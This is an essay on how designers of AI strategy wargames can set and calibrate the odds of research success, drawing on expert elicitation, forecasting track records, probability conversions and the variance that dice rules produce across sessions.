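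Averaging experts' estimates can hide disagreement about whether a project is possible at all. Suppose half the experts give a project no chance and the other half give it 60% per turn. The average is 30% per turn, which would give a team an 88% chance of succeeding within six turns. But if each half is equally likely to be right, the chance is only about 50%, because more attempts don't help if the project is impossible.

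The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) estimates the chance of a research milestone by multiplying the chance that the result is possible by the chance that the proposed project would achieve it if it is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new training method can work and, if it can, a 40% chance per turn that a lab gets it working. The lab's chance of success in the first turn is 20%. Each failure makes it less likely that the method can work, so the chance falls to 15% after one failed turn and 11% after two. None of the dice rules from other games lowers the odds in this way, although it seems a natural way to model a speculative idea.

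Experts have to be given the research budget as a number. Verdolini and colleagues list 21 energy studies that told experts how much public money to assume and five that did not, which left the experts to guess future budgets and average over them. Labels such as "high" can mislead, because the highest solar budget was $342 million in one research group's study and $4.09 billion in another's, or 12 times as much.

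### A procedure for a research roll

The designer first needs a definition that experts can't read in different ways. It should pass what decision analysts call the clarity test, which means that everyone should be able to agree afterwards on what happened. "Human-level AI" fails this test. "Superhuman AI researcher" also fails if it means an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have its best human researchers and no AI, because no company is likely to face that choice.

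The Forecasting Research Institute had a related problem with its expert panel. Panel members estimated what share of the panel would pick "rapid progress" as the best description of events at the end of 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The two can differ, because an expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the institute corrected the wording after criticism.

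A usable question also states the period, the lab's resources and the conditions in the outside world. For example:

> On 1 January 2027 a lab has 1,000 research staff and 500,000 AI chips, and no government restricts its work. What is the chance that by 30 June one of its models will complete at least 10 of 20 unseen software projects, each of which took a professional 150 to 180 hours? What would the chance be if a government grant had doubled the lab's staff and chips on 1 January, or quadrupled them?

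Mentioning the grant matters because an expert told only that the lab had doubled its resources might infer that investors had seen promising results, and raise the odds for that reason. That increase wouldn't apply in the game, where a player buys extra dice without having seen any such results.

Suppose three experts give these answers. The last column shows λ, the exponent on spending, calculated from each row's figures for current and quadrupled resources.

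| | Current resources | Double | Quadruple | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10% | 14% | 19% | 0.5 |
| Expert B | 30% | 51% | 76% | 1 |
| Expert C | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Median | 10% | 14% | 19% | 0.5 |
| Mean | 15% | 23% | 33% | 0.66 |

The designer now has an estimate of how spending affects the odds, which a trend in the best model's scores can't provide. The invented answers also show why the experts' reasons matter as much as their figures. Expert B treats research as an ordinary dice pool. Expert C may think the lab is waiting for an idea that money can't buy, or may not have thought about the second and third questions. A short interview with Expert C would show which explanation is right.

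Several methods from energy research help at this stage. Some teams asked about extreme outcomes first, so that experts wouldn't stay too close to the present. Some asked the same question in two ways, first naming a future cost and asking for the chance of reaching it, then naming a chance and asking for the cost. Verdolini and colleagues warn that experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow when they are given chances and asked for values, and that preset values can bias their answers towards those values. Asking both ways takes longer, and only 18% of the studies did it.

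Another quick check is to ask about two periods. If an expert gives a 20% chance of success within six months and 25% within a year, then if the research hasn't succeeded in the first six months, the implied chance that it will in the next six is only 6%. The expert may believe that, but will more likely want to change one of the numbers.

The panel can be small. *BPEA Appendix*, a report on elicitations about economic growth and emissions, gives about six experts as a working minimum, with diminishing returns beyond 20. Verdolini and colleagues cite work that found diminishing returns after three or four, because experts on a new technology all draw on the same limited knowledge. Six people from different labs, universities and government agencies are therefore better than 20 from one lab.

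Some elicitors also test their experts. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* describes a method in which experts answer about ten questions from their own field whose answers the elicitors know or will learn. For each question, the expert gives a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. A well-calibrated expert would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting only two of ten ranges right. Giving more weight to experts who do well on these questions can improve the combined answer considerably, but it's hard to find test questions that resemble a forecast several years ahead.

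Researchers disagree about whether and how to combine experts' answers. Granger Morgan, a longtime advocate of elicitation, argues that decision-makers should see each expert's view separately. A simple average performs well in many comparisons, and medians also have advantages. A game can reasonably use the median or mean in its standard rules and print the individual answers beside it.

Keeping the individual answers also helps a designer avoid overstating the odds of success over several turns. At current resources, the mean of the three experts is 15% per turn, and a lab that rolled at 15% for six turns would succeed 62% of the time. Working out each expert's six-turn figure first and then averaging gives 54%. This figure is lower because if Expert C is right, C is right in all six turns. A designer can reproduce this link between turns by choosing one expert's odds at random before each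 game and using them throughout.

### Why words don't work as odds

A facilitator could instead ask the players during a turn how likely a project is to succeed, but most would answer in words rather than numbers. Tom Mouat's lecture *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* points out that English has no adjective that most people take to mean a 30% chance of success. This is a problem for research rolls because the chance of rolling 5 or higher on one six-sided die is 33%. In his slides, Mouat asks for a percentage even for "definitely" and "impossible".

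Small differences in how facilitators interpret a word like "likely" compound over the stages of a project, and neither the facilitators nor the players would know that the odds differed between sessions. If one facilitator takes "likely" to mean 60% and another 80%, a project with three "likely" stages succeeds 22% of the time in the first facilitator's session and 51% in the second's.

Estimating the odds is harder during a game because players have a stake in the answer, the first person to speak can anchor everyone else, and a fluent research plan sounds more likely to work than it is. The experts in Si and colleagues' experiment overrated the AI's ideas for this last reason, even though they had no deadline and nothing to win. Rulings also vary more when the rulebook gives no starting number, as Epstein found with AI judges.

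If an unforeseen project needs odds during play, the facilitator can ask people who aren't on the team to write down privately how many faces of a die should count as a success, then take the median. Before the session, the facilitator could instead print a card that defines "likely" as a roll of 3 or higher. The card makes rulings consistent, though someone still has to choose that threshold.

### What happened to the energy forecasts

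Some energy elicitations are old enough that researchers have checked them. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' forecasts for six technologies with the costs observed in 2019. They also generated forecasts from simple models, using only data from before each forecast date. Some models assumed that costs fall at a steady rate over time, and others that costs fall as the world builds more of a technology.

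The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer in five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. But both methods were too pessimistic, as costs fell further than the median forecast in five of the six technologies. Most of the solar elicitations, for example, took place before prices began to plunge around 2010.

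This is limited evidence for starting from a trend where one exists. Six related technologies over at most ten years amount to only a few independent tests, because the same policies and markets pushed down several of the costs together. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models generally beat experts. Their study also compared costs, not chances of success at different budgets, so it doesn't show whether experts can judge how extra money changes those chances.

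Experts may do better when asked to describe a technology than when asked to forecast its progress. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts to rate how complex a technology's parts were and how much each installation had to be customised. They then used past data to turn those ratings into rates of cost reduction. In tests on three technologies with known histories, between 83% and 100% of the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs. A similar method for AI could ask experts how easily a lab can check a system's work automatically, or how many experiments must run in sequence, and convert the answers into a pace of progress, but nobody has the historical data for that conversion yet.

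### Forecasts of AI progress

The largest published test of AI forecasts began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) for a tournament on threats to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by 2025. Four concerned AI's performance on tests: competition mathematics, multiple-choice academic questions, reading comprehension and the International Mathematical Olympiad. Participants gave these chances to what actually happened:

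| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI improved faster than either group expected on all four questions. If the outcomes had been independent, the specialists' forecasts would have implied a 1-in-500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. But one burst of progress in language models drove all four, so this looks more like one large mistake about the pace of progress than four separate ones. The Olympiad question also exaggerates the pattern a little, since it was settled by 2025 only because AI had won, while questions about slower milestones remain open.

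The same people, however, overestimated progress in climate technology, so a designer can't assume that experts always underestimate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also cost far more than they predicted.

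Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the rule. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities, which suit such a rule. Accuracy on the short-term questions was also almost unrelated to people's views about risks over the rest of the century, so predicting next year's benchmarks well is a weak reason to trust someone's odds for superintelligence.

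The institute's later panel made many of the same errors. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions in mathematics. Spread evenly over that period, this is about 3% per six-month turn. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, within the first two turns, though formal validation could take several years. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for such a result was about 2054.

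Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared these and other forecasts with 18 months of results. Most forecasters had expected METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was $100 billion by July. Todd, who was on the panel, expected AI to solve 32% of the very hard FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026, but the figure reached 94% in September.

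Leaders of AI companies were the main group that expected progress too soon, and they were only slightly off. Todd suggests that what they expected in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. Most forecasters were also right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Forecasts of AI's capabilities and of its effects on the world can be wrong in different directions, which matters for games that include both.

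Forecasters correct for their own past errors. Todd's early forecasts were often halfway between the old, slower trend and the newer one. By the end of 2025 Todd had fixed this, and the later forecasts were more accurate. Raising every expert's odds to correct for the past would therefore make the odds too high for experts who have already raised their own.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how quickly this can happen. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved one author's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines had barely changed. Less than three months later the group shortened them sharply, mainly because METR's estimates implied that AI had already sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even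 the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that. A game that uses a forecast should print the forecast's date in the rules.

Experts also consistently disagree with one another. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. A designer who uses only the median expert's range would leave out about half of the variation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, the median forecasts for a hard programming benchmark were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030.

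### Asking AI for the odds

AI systems are now a cheap alternative to a panel. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Their lead fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer, which is statistically a tie. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports a similar tie on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark in July.

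In a few minutes, a designer could ask several AI models the question about the software projects at ten different budgets, which is more repetition than a human panel would tolerate. But the models may share blind spots, as experts with the same training do. Adding bots didn't help in the Metaculus contest, where a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

Good results on current events may not carry over to questions about research. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. The platforms' crowds were broadly calibrated, but showed systematic bias in some of the areas with the largest consequences. Forecasting what a lab would achieve with four times its budget is harder still, because nobody finds out the answer unless the lab gets the money.

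### Turning a date into odds for each turn

Most published forecasts give a date, which has to be converted into a chance per turn. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A game that starts in January 2027 with six-month turns has two turns before that date. If the odds are the same in every turn, the chance of failing in one turn is the kth root of the chance of failing in all k turns. This is the same conversion as for shortening a turn. A 35% chance over two turns becomes 19% per turn, and a 65% chance becomes 41%. On a six-sided die, 19% is about one face and 41% is about two and a half. A ten-sided die fits better, since success on two faces gives a 36% chance over the two turns and success on four faces gives 64%.

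| Chance before 2028 | Field, per turn | Faces of a six-sided die | Ten-sided die | Each of four equal labs, per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 19% | 1.2 | 9 or higher | 5% |
| 50% | 29% | 1.8 | 8 or higher | 8% |
| 65% | 41% | 2.5 | 7 or higher | 12% |

Lifland and colleagues expect AI to overtake the best AI researchers at some point in 2027 and then go on to other fields, so the second half of the year should have better odds than the first. Equal odds in both turns are the simplest choice, but they don't fit this forecast very well. A 10% chance in the first turn and 44% in the second also comes to 50% for the year, and gives players more time to react. Where a suitable measurement exists, its trend can show how the odds should rise from turn to turn.

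The forecast is about the whole field, so the designer has to convert it into a chance for each lab. Suppose the field's chance of success is 29% per turn and there are four equal labs. The field fails only if all four labs fail, so each lab's chance of failure is the fourth root of 71%, or about 92%, and its chance of success is about 8%. Each lab can roll a twelve-sided die and succeed on one face, which gives a chance of about 8.3%.

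Giving every lab the 29% is an easy mistake. It would raise the field's chance to 75% per turn and 94% over the year, when the forecast for the year was 50%. Real labs also aren't equal. If experts thought that one lab accounted for 40% of the field's hazard and the others for 30%, 20% and 10%, their chances per turn would be about 13%, 10%, 7% and 3%.

Neither the 29% nor the 8% is conditional on spending. Lifland and colleagues' only condition is that no substantial deliberate slowdown takes place, so their figure includes whatever they expect labs to spend, along with everything else they expect to happen. We can't tell from it what a lab's chance would be if its players doubled the budget. That depends on λ. The 8% would become 16% if λ were 1 and about 12% if it were 0.5, and it would stay at 8% if λ were 0. All three values of λ reproduce the original forecast exactly if nobody changes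 their spending.

The slowdown condition is a bigger problem in games about policy. If the players sign a treaty to pause research, the forecast no longer applies, and the designer needs a different number. The forecast also covers only the first arrival, so a facilitator can't use it to decide whether the other three labs should keep rolling at 8% or catch up quickly by copying the leader.

### Forecasting alongside a game

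Society Speaks' *Integrating Forecasting with Gaming* (2026) summarises a RAND paper of the same name on how US defence organisations can strengthen decision-making, learning and strategic assessment by combining forecasting methods with games. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) presents forecasting as a way for intelligence analysts to supplement, not replace, scenario planning and red teaming (taking the adversary's side).

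RAND and Metaculus have also developed a more detailed method, integrated strategic forecasting. It combines scenarios, which help people imagine different futures without showing which is more likely, with forecasts, which give probabilities but only for narrow questions. A team first agrees on a topic and writes several scenarios. It breaks each one down into the forces behind it and the signs that it is happening, then turns the signs into questions with checkable answers. The team prioritizes the questions whose answers would most help with a decision. Forecasters supply probabilities and reasons, which the team uses to revise the scenarios, and the cycle repeats as answers come in.

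For an AI game, one scenario might be that AI takes over most of a lab's research. A sign of this would be a lab's models choosing most of its experiments, and the question for forecasters might be whether any leading lab will report that by June 2027. If they gave it a 70% chance and it didn't happen, the designer would have a reason to lower the odds of later technologies that depend on it. The method produces well-chosen questions and a schedule for revisiting them, but the designer still has to decide how much to change the odds and how to convert the forecasts into dice rolls.

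In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, two RAND forecasters give advice that would help set these odds. Joseph Matveyenko starts from a base rate and moves gradually. If news suggests that a 20% estimate should rise to 80%, he might at first go only a third of the way, to 40%. Chris Adams finds questions about events with a near-zero chance of little practical use and prefers to forecast quantities. Asking how long a task AI will be able to complete by June should therefore be more informative than asking whether superintelligence will arrive by then. Matveyenko considers forecasts three to 12 months ahead useful for operational decisions. In a game with six-month turns, that means forecasting one or two turns ahead.

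RAND has since closed its public forecasting programme but keeps an archive of 298 scored questions, with the outcome of each and a record of how the crowd's estimate changed. Designers could use the technology questions to see how far to trust a crowd.

Even an excellent forecast becomes less applicable as a game goes on. Forecasters estimate what will happen in the real world, where governments and companies behave roughly as expected, but by the third turn the players may have nationalised a lab or bombed a data centre. The designer can ask the experts about a few of these situations in advance, in the same way as for different budgets. For the rest, the facilitator will have to start from the experts' original odds and adjust them by judgement.

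## How much results should vary from run to run

The odds designers set for each turn also determine how much results vary between plays of the same game (run-to-run variance). Designers can calculate this variance before anyone plays and decide whether they want that much.

### The spread a dice rule produces

In the running example, a lab with three dice gains a level in 70% of turns. If the chance per turn is P and the lab needs r levels, the number of turns it takes has

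mean = r/P and standard deviation = √(r(1 − P))/P

Four levels take 5.7 turns on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1.5 turns. With six-month turns, the average is 34 months and the standard deviation is nine months. About a quarter of labs finish in four turns, the fastest possible time, and 88% finish within seven.

Luck matters less as a game gets longer, because good and bad turns cancel out. The standard deviation of the time taken is 54% of the average for one level, 27% for four levels and 14% for sixteen. If the designer splits each level into four smaller ones and shortens the turn from six months to a month and a half, the lab still takes 34 months on average to get as far as before, but the standard deviation halves to less than five months. More rolls therefore make the ending easier to predict, even if the designer added them to make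 the game feel uncertain.

### Drawing the pace once per game

In a game with sixteen levels and fixed odds, advanced AI would arrive at nearly the same time in every session. Forecasters give date ranges that span many years, mainly because they are uncertain about the pace itself, and extra rolls can't represent that uncertainty.

A designer can represent it by drawing the pace once, before the game, and keeping it throughout. The law of total variance then gives the spread:

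variance of the result = average variance at each pace + variance of the averages

Suppose a lab's hidden chance of gaining a level each turn is fixed at either 40% or 90%, with each equally likely. At 40%, gaining four levels takes 10 turns on average, with a variance of 15 (the variance is the square of the standard deviation). At 90%, it takes 4.4 turns on average, with a variance of 0.5. The two variances average 7.7, which is the part due to luck. The overall average is 7.2 turns, and each of the two averages is 2.8 turns from it. The square of that distance is also about 7.7, which is the part due to the hidden chance. The total variance is about 15.5, half from each source, so the standard deviation is 3.9 turns.

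Replacing the two paces with their average, 65% per turn, would be a mistake because it would make research faster and remove more than half of the spread. Four levels would then take only 6.2 turns, with a standard deviation of 1.8.

In a longer game, luck cancels out but the pace does not:

| Levels needed | Spread relative to average, fixed odds of 70% | Spread relative to average, hidden pace | Share of variance due to the hidden pace |
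|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 86% | 20% |
| 4 | 27% | 54% | 50% |
| 8 | 19% | 47% | 67% |
| 16 | 14% | 43% | 80% |

Before the session, the facilitator takes a minute to flip a coin for a slow or fast game and write down the result. Each lab rolls three dice. In a slow game only a 6 counts as a success, which gives a 42% chance of at least one success. In a fast game a 4 or higher counts, which raises the chance to 88%. The same threshold applies to every lab in every turn, because the pace here depends on the technology and not on the lab. A designer with more than two plausible paces can write each on a card, add extra copies of the likelier ones and draw one card. If part of the uncertainty concerns a single lab, such as whether its unusual approach can work at all, that lab needs its own draw.

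The facilitator has to roll where the players can't see, because seeing a 4 fail would reveal the pace. But the players should know which paces are possible, so that they can learn from early results as real forecasters do. In the example with chances of 40% and 90%, a failed first turn is six times as likely in a slow game as in a fast one, so it should raise a player's estimate that the game is slow from 50% to 86%. A success should raise the estimate that it is fast from 50% to 69%. The lab's expected chance of success in the second turn is then 47% after a failure and 75% after a success, although the true chance hasn't changed.

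This gives players a reason to watch their rivals' research, which ordinary dice rolls don't. It also makes secrecy more valuable, because a lab that hides a breakthrough also hides evidence about the pace. But players can work out the pace quickly when there are several labs. If four labs all succeed in the first turn, the odds are about 26 to 1 that the game is fast. A designer can keep players in doubt for longer by choosing paces that are closer together. If the chances of success are 60% in a slow game and 80% in a fast one, one failure raises the estimate that the game is slow to only 67%.

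### The dispute over dice

Wargamers disagree about whether chance belongs in a game. Mouat's *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* gives several reasons to include it: very little is certain, designers can't account for every factor and shouldn't try to, and dice produce a range of results. In a research roll, the dice can stand for everything the rules leave out, such as a software bug that ruins a training run or a senior researcher who resigns.

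Surprise is also useful in itself. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), all of the US Naval War College, argue in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* that the central value of a wargame is in how people respond to unexpected events, such as the loss of an aircraft carrier. Before games at the college, experts meet to agree on tables of probabilities for common types of combat. In an AI strategy game, a rival lab that reaches a capability two turns early could test how a government team responds to surprise, but not if the team knew the schedule.

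But Mouat also asks whether chance is necessary. Leaders' decisions may matter most, the effects of chance can distract from them, and many successful games don't use chance. Some players dislike dice because they associate them with children's games or confuse taking risks with gambling. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) records similar doubts among military wargamers. Jeff Appleget of the Naval Postgraduate School said that dice can eliminate ambiguity but may seem inappropriately random. Jeremy Sepinsky of CNA, a research organisation that runs wargames for the US military, argued that a debate among experts identifies and weighs likely outcomes much more robustly than dice alone.

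Debate can make results vary too little from game to game if the experts always choose the most likely outcome. Suppose they agree that a lab has a 70% chance of success each turn, so they rule that it succeeds every turn. The lab will reach the fourth level in four turns in every game, although by the experts' own estimate this should happen in only about a quarter of games. The experts could instead set the odds by debate and then roll dice, as in a matrix game.

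The stronger objection is that a single roll can decide what players learn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that when a race in Intelligence Rising ends without a lasting agreement, dice nearly always decide the outcome for humanity. A roll is typically needed even when everyone has kept to an agreement. The designers say everyone should find it unacceptable to leave humanity's survival to dice, so the players' discomfort is part of the message.

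Some of what players learn from these rolls, such as why a race is dangerous, comes from the rules and doesn't depend on how the dice land in one game. Several teams often develop the most advanced AI in the final turn, and each then rolls separately for safety. If any system is unsafe, the story ends badly. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 80% with one team but only 51% with three.

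Players can also learn the opposite of what the odds imply from a single game. A group that spends four hours building trust and raises the chance of a safe system to 90% will still lose one game in ten, while a reckless group with a 30% chance will win three in ten. Facilitators can reduce the problem by announcing the odds before the roll and discussing them afterwards, so that players judge their decisions by the risk they took as well as by the ending.

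### When someone overrules the dice

The best-known story about overruling dice comes from Japan's rehearsal for the Battle of Midway. In May 1942, Admiral Yamamoto held a four-day wargame aboard the battleship *Yamato*, with his chief of staff, Ugaki Matome, as chief umpire. The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) recounts that the American side's player sent bombers from Midway to attack the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled two dice and got nine hits, enough to sink *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, which saved *Akagi*. *Kaga* sank but reappeared in a later game about the next operation. In the real battle a month later, American aircraft destroyed both ships and a third carrier on the first day.

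Museum curator Rob Doane thinks the umpire, Ugaki, made a sound ruling in the Japanese war game before Midway, if the ruling happened at all. In the popular version, the Japanese ignored a warning. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway* says the game's results were remarkably close to what actually happened, and that the umpire ruled them impossible. But the only witness who left an account was Fuchida Mitsuo, an airman whose book about the battle contains other known errors. Doane also points out that the bombers in the game flew from land. In the real battle, land-based B-17s dropped dozens of bombs on the carriers from high altitude and hit nothing, while dive bombers did the damage.

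The dice roll may not have been unusual. If the number of hits was the total of the two dice, nine or more would come up 28% of the time, and the average attack would score seven. The problem would then be the table, which made high-altitude bombing far too effective, and reducing one result to three would leave the next attack just as overpowered.

A facilitator who thinks a research result is absurd can check whether the odds are set wrong. Suppose a lab reaches the fourth level in four turns and the facilitator cancels the last success as unrealistic. If the rule stays the same, this situation will arise in about a quarter of games, so the remedy is to change the odds for every team before the next session. If the odds are right and the result is just unlucky, it should stand. Facilitators who cancel only the results they dislike make the real odds differ from the printed ones by an amount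 nobody at the table can work out.

Professional games can have bad tables too. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, decided against adapting a game that US war colleges use widely. In that game, according to CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), a modern fighter attacking another succeeds on a 7 or higher on a 12-sided die, a 50% chance. In most real conflicts, fewer than 1% of sorties ended in the loss of an aircraft.

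### What repeated runs can show

CSIS built a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and used dice for much of the combat. When 25 supersonic missiles attack a group of ships, players roll a 20-sided die. A roll of 1 to 6 means no hits, middling rolls mean one to three, and a 20 destroys the whole group. The designers calculated the table from the chances of malfunction, interception and missing, then added a 5% chance of a catastrophic mistake by each side. Without those mistakes, the figures imply an average of about half a hit per attack, so a deterministic rule would never produce a disaster. CSIS prefers a table of probable outcomes because combat has produced extreme results throughout history. The same argument supports including rare large gains in a research rule.

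Some of the largest differences between runs of CSIS's games came from the players' choices rather than the dice. In one game, the Chinese player tried to defend China's coast while invading Taiwan, and lost the entire invasion fleet in a single turn. If CSIS had played only that game, it would have drawn a highly erroneous conclusion, because the result turned out to be an outlier when other players tried different strategies. In another pair of games, one group fired its missiles as quickly as possible and the other saved them. An AI game has the same problem, so a designer could remove every die and still see AGI arrive in turn 3 with one group and never with another.

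Cancian and Heginbotham's *The First Battle of the Next War* reports that CSIS ran its wargame 24 times and that China failed to conquer Taiwan in most scenarios. According to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*, only three of those runs used the base case, and the other 21 changed its assumptions. Three runs are too few to establish a win rate, because a side with a 70% chance of winning each run would win all three 34% of the time, and a side with a 50% chance would do so 13% of the time.

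CSIS varied assumptions, such as whether Japan lets American forces use its bases, to find out which ones mattered, and it doesn't treat the results as statistical projections. It took a similar approach in a later blockade game. CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) describes 26 runs, including 19 in which the designers fixed how far each side would escalate and five in which the players chose. This seems the right use of a few expensive games, but a handful of runs can identify an important assumption only if its effect is large compared with the differences that players and dice produce.

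The number of games needed to detect a smaller effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a designer wants to know whether an inspection treaty raises the share of games that end safely from p₁ to p₂. With the usual standards, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number of games needed with the treaty, and again without it, is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

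Telling a 50% rate from a 70% rate takes about 90 games in each condition, or 180 in all. Facilitators ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising in nearly four years, and at that pace the comparison would take about 16 years. If they had split those 43 games evenly between the two conditions, they would have had just over a one-in-four chance of detecting the difference.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that those games also varied in many other ways. Most had eight to 12 participants, but conference games had 20 to 60, and the players ranged from newcomers to people who work in AI. Facilitators differed in how they decided whether an advanced system was safe, and they filled in a form about what happened for only 17 of the games. The designers' observations about recurring behaviour are still useful, but they can't support a claim that one policy succeeds 20 percentage points more often than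 another.

More repetitions wouldn't show that the odds are right. There Will Be Games' *Shit Happens* quotes the wargame designer Philip Sabin on simulated ancient battles. He wrote that the pattern over many trials matches the designer's own judgement of what mattered more closely than individual trials do.

### Ways to reduce the luck

The simplest way to remove luck is a fixed schedule that gives everyone the average result, like the deterministic gunnery rule that Turnitsa describes. A lab with three dice would always gain its fourth level in turn 6. This makes decisions easier to compare, but players may learn the schedule and time their treaties and attacks around it. A facilitator can prevent this by preparing a fast schedule and a slow one and secretly drawing one of them, which keeps players uncertain about the pace without bringing back the luck of the dice.

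Drawing cards from a deck involves less luck than rolling dice, but doesn't remove it. Suppose a lab draws one card per turn from a ten-card deck with seven successes, without returning cards to the deck. Its first draw has a 70% chance of success, as in the running example. Gaining four levels takes 5.5 turns on average, but the standard deviation falls from 1.5 turns to 1.0. The lab can't take more than seven turns, because the deck has only three failures.

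Partial success reduces the variation even more. If only a 6 counts as a success, but a turn in which all three dice fail still earns half a level, four levels take 5.8 turns with a standard deviation of 0.8. Players also get something for a bad roll, which may make dice easier for sceptics to accept. Counting every successful die towards a total would not reduce the variation. If four levels required five successes altogether and extra successes carried over, the standard deviation would be 1.8 turns, more than in the running example, because a lucky lab could advance several levels at once.

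| Rule for a lab on its way to the fourth level | Average turns | Standard deviation | Slowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, three dice | 5.7 | 1.5 | No limit |
| Ten-card deck, seven successes | 5.5 | 1.0 | 7 turns |
| Only a 6 succeeds, but failure earns half a level | 5.8 | 0.8 | 8 turns |
| Fixed schedule | 6 | 0 | 6 turns |
| Hidden pace of 40% or 90% per turn | 7.2 | 3.9 | No limit |

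A designer comparing two policies can also use the same random outcomes in both sets of games. Burns and colleagues describe a game at the Naval Postgraduate School in which students ran two friendly teams at the same time, only one of which had a new set of undersea capabilities. An AI game could run the same way, with a treaty at only one table and the same hidden pace at both.

Suppose the treaty delays the fourth level by two turns. If the facilitator draws a pace of 40% or 90% separately for each game, detecting the delay takes about 61 games with the treaty and 61 without. If the games run in pairs that share a pace, about 30 pairs are enough. The designer can also give both tables the same list of die rolls, so a lab that rolls a 6 in turn 2 at one table also rolls it at the other. This helps less once the players' decisions make the two games diverge. Sharing draws can't remove differences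 between the players, which this calculation leaves out.

Designers can also record the odds of the final roll instead of its result. If a group ends with a 70% chance that its AI is safe, the designer writes down 0.7, whatever the roll. Suppose these odds average 50% without a treaty and 70% with one, and typically vary by 20 percentage points from group to group. Detecting the treaty's effect then takes about 16 games of each kind, instead of about 90 when only results are recorded. The players can still roll for the ending, but the method works only if the facilitator sets the odds before the roll.

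Designers can also replay a game from a turning point. Charles Starkey told the Naval War College forum that STORM, a combat model, can restart with new orders from checkpoints 12 simulated hours apart. A facilitator can do much the same by photographing the board and saving each team's notes. In the online game of Intelligence Rising in which Alphabet's last die failed, a second group could have taken over just after the roll and played on as if Alphabet had achieved AGI.

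Both branches are informative because the designer knows the odds of reaching each one. Suppose groups end in catastrophe 80% of the time after the die succeeds and 10% of the time after it fails. With a one-in-three chance of success, the overall risk from that point is 33%. Without the replay, a designer would need many full sessions to see the rarer branch often enough. But the 33% applies only to that situation, because every branch shares the same earlier history. Either choice of players for the replay also has a drawback. The original group knows how the first ending went, and CSIS notes that such learning adds another variable. A new group would lack the trust and suspicion that the original players developed over three hours.

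### How much chance a game needs

The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory chooses its adjudication method by the purpose of the game. At the forum that Burns and colleagues record, its game designer Philip Dupree said that games for discovering or exploring ideas need only plausible outcomes. Research games, which change one thing at a time, need results that designers can compare. Games that test a specific recommendation need the most detail, and the laboratory rarely runs them. Designers of AI strategy games can likewise set the odds of research success according to the game's purpose.

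A teaching game has to fit into an afternoon. In a five-round session, a lab with three dice would fail to reach the fourth level 46% of the time. If no other lab reached it either, the session would end before the players had dealt with advanced AI. The designer can keep the dice for early levels, where bad luck forces players to change their plans, and guarantee that the last level arrives by the final round. One lucky or unlucky roll does little harm if the debrief covers the odds.

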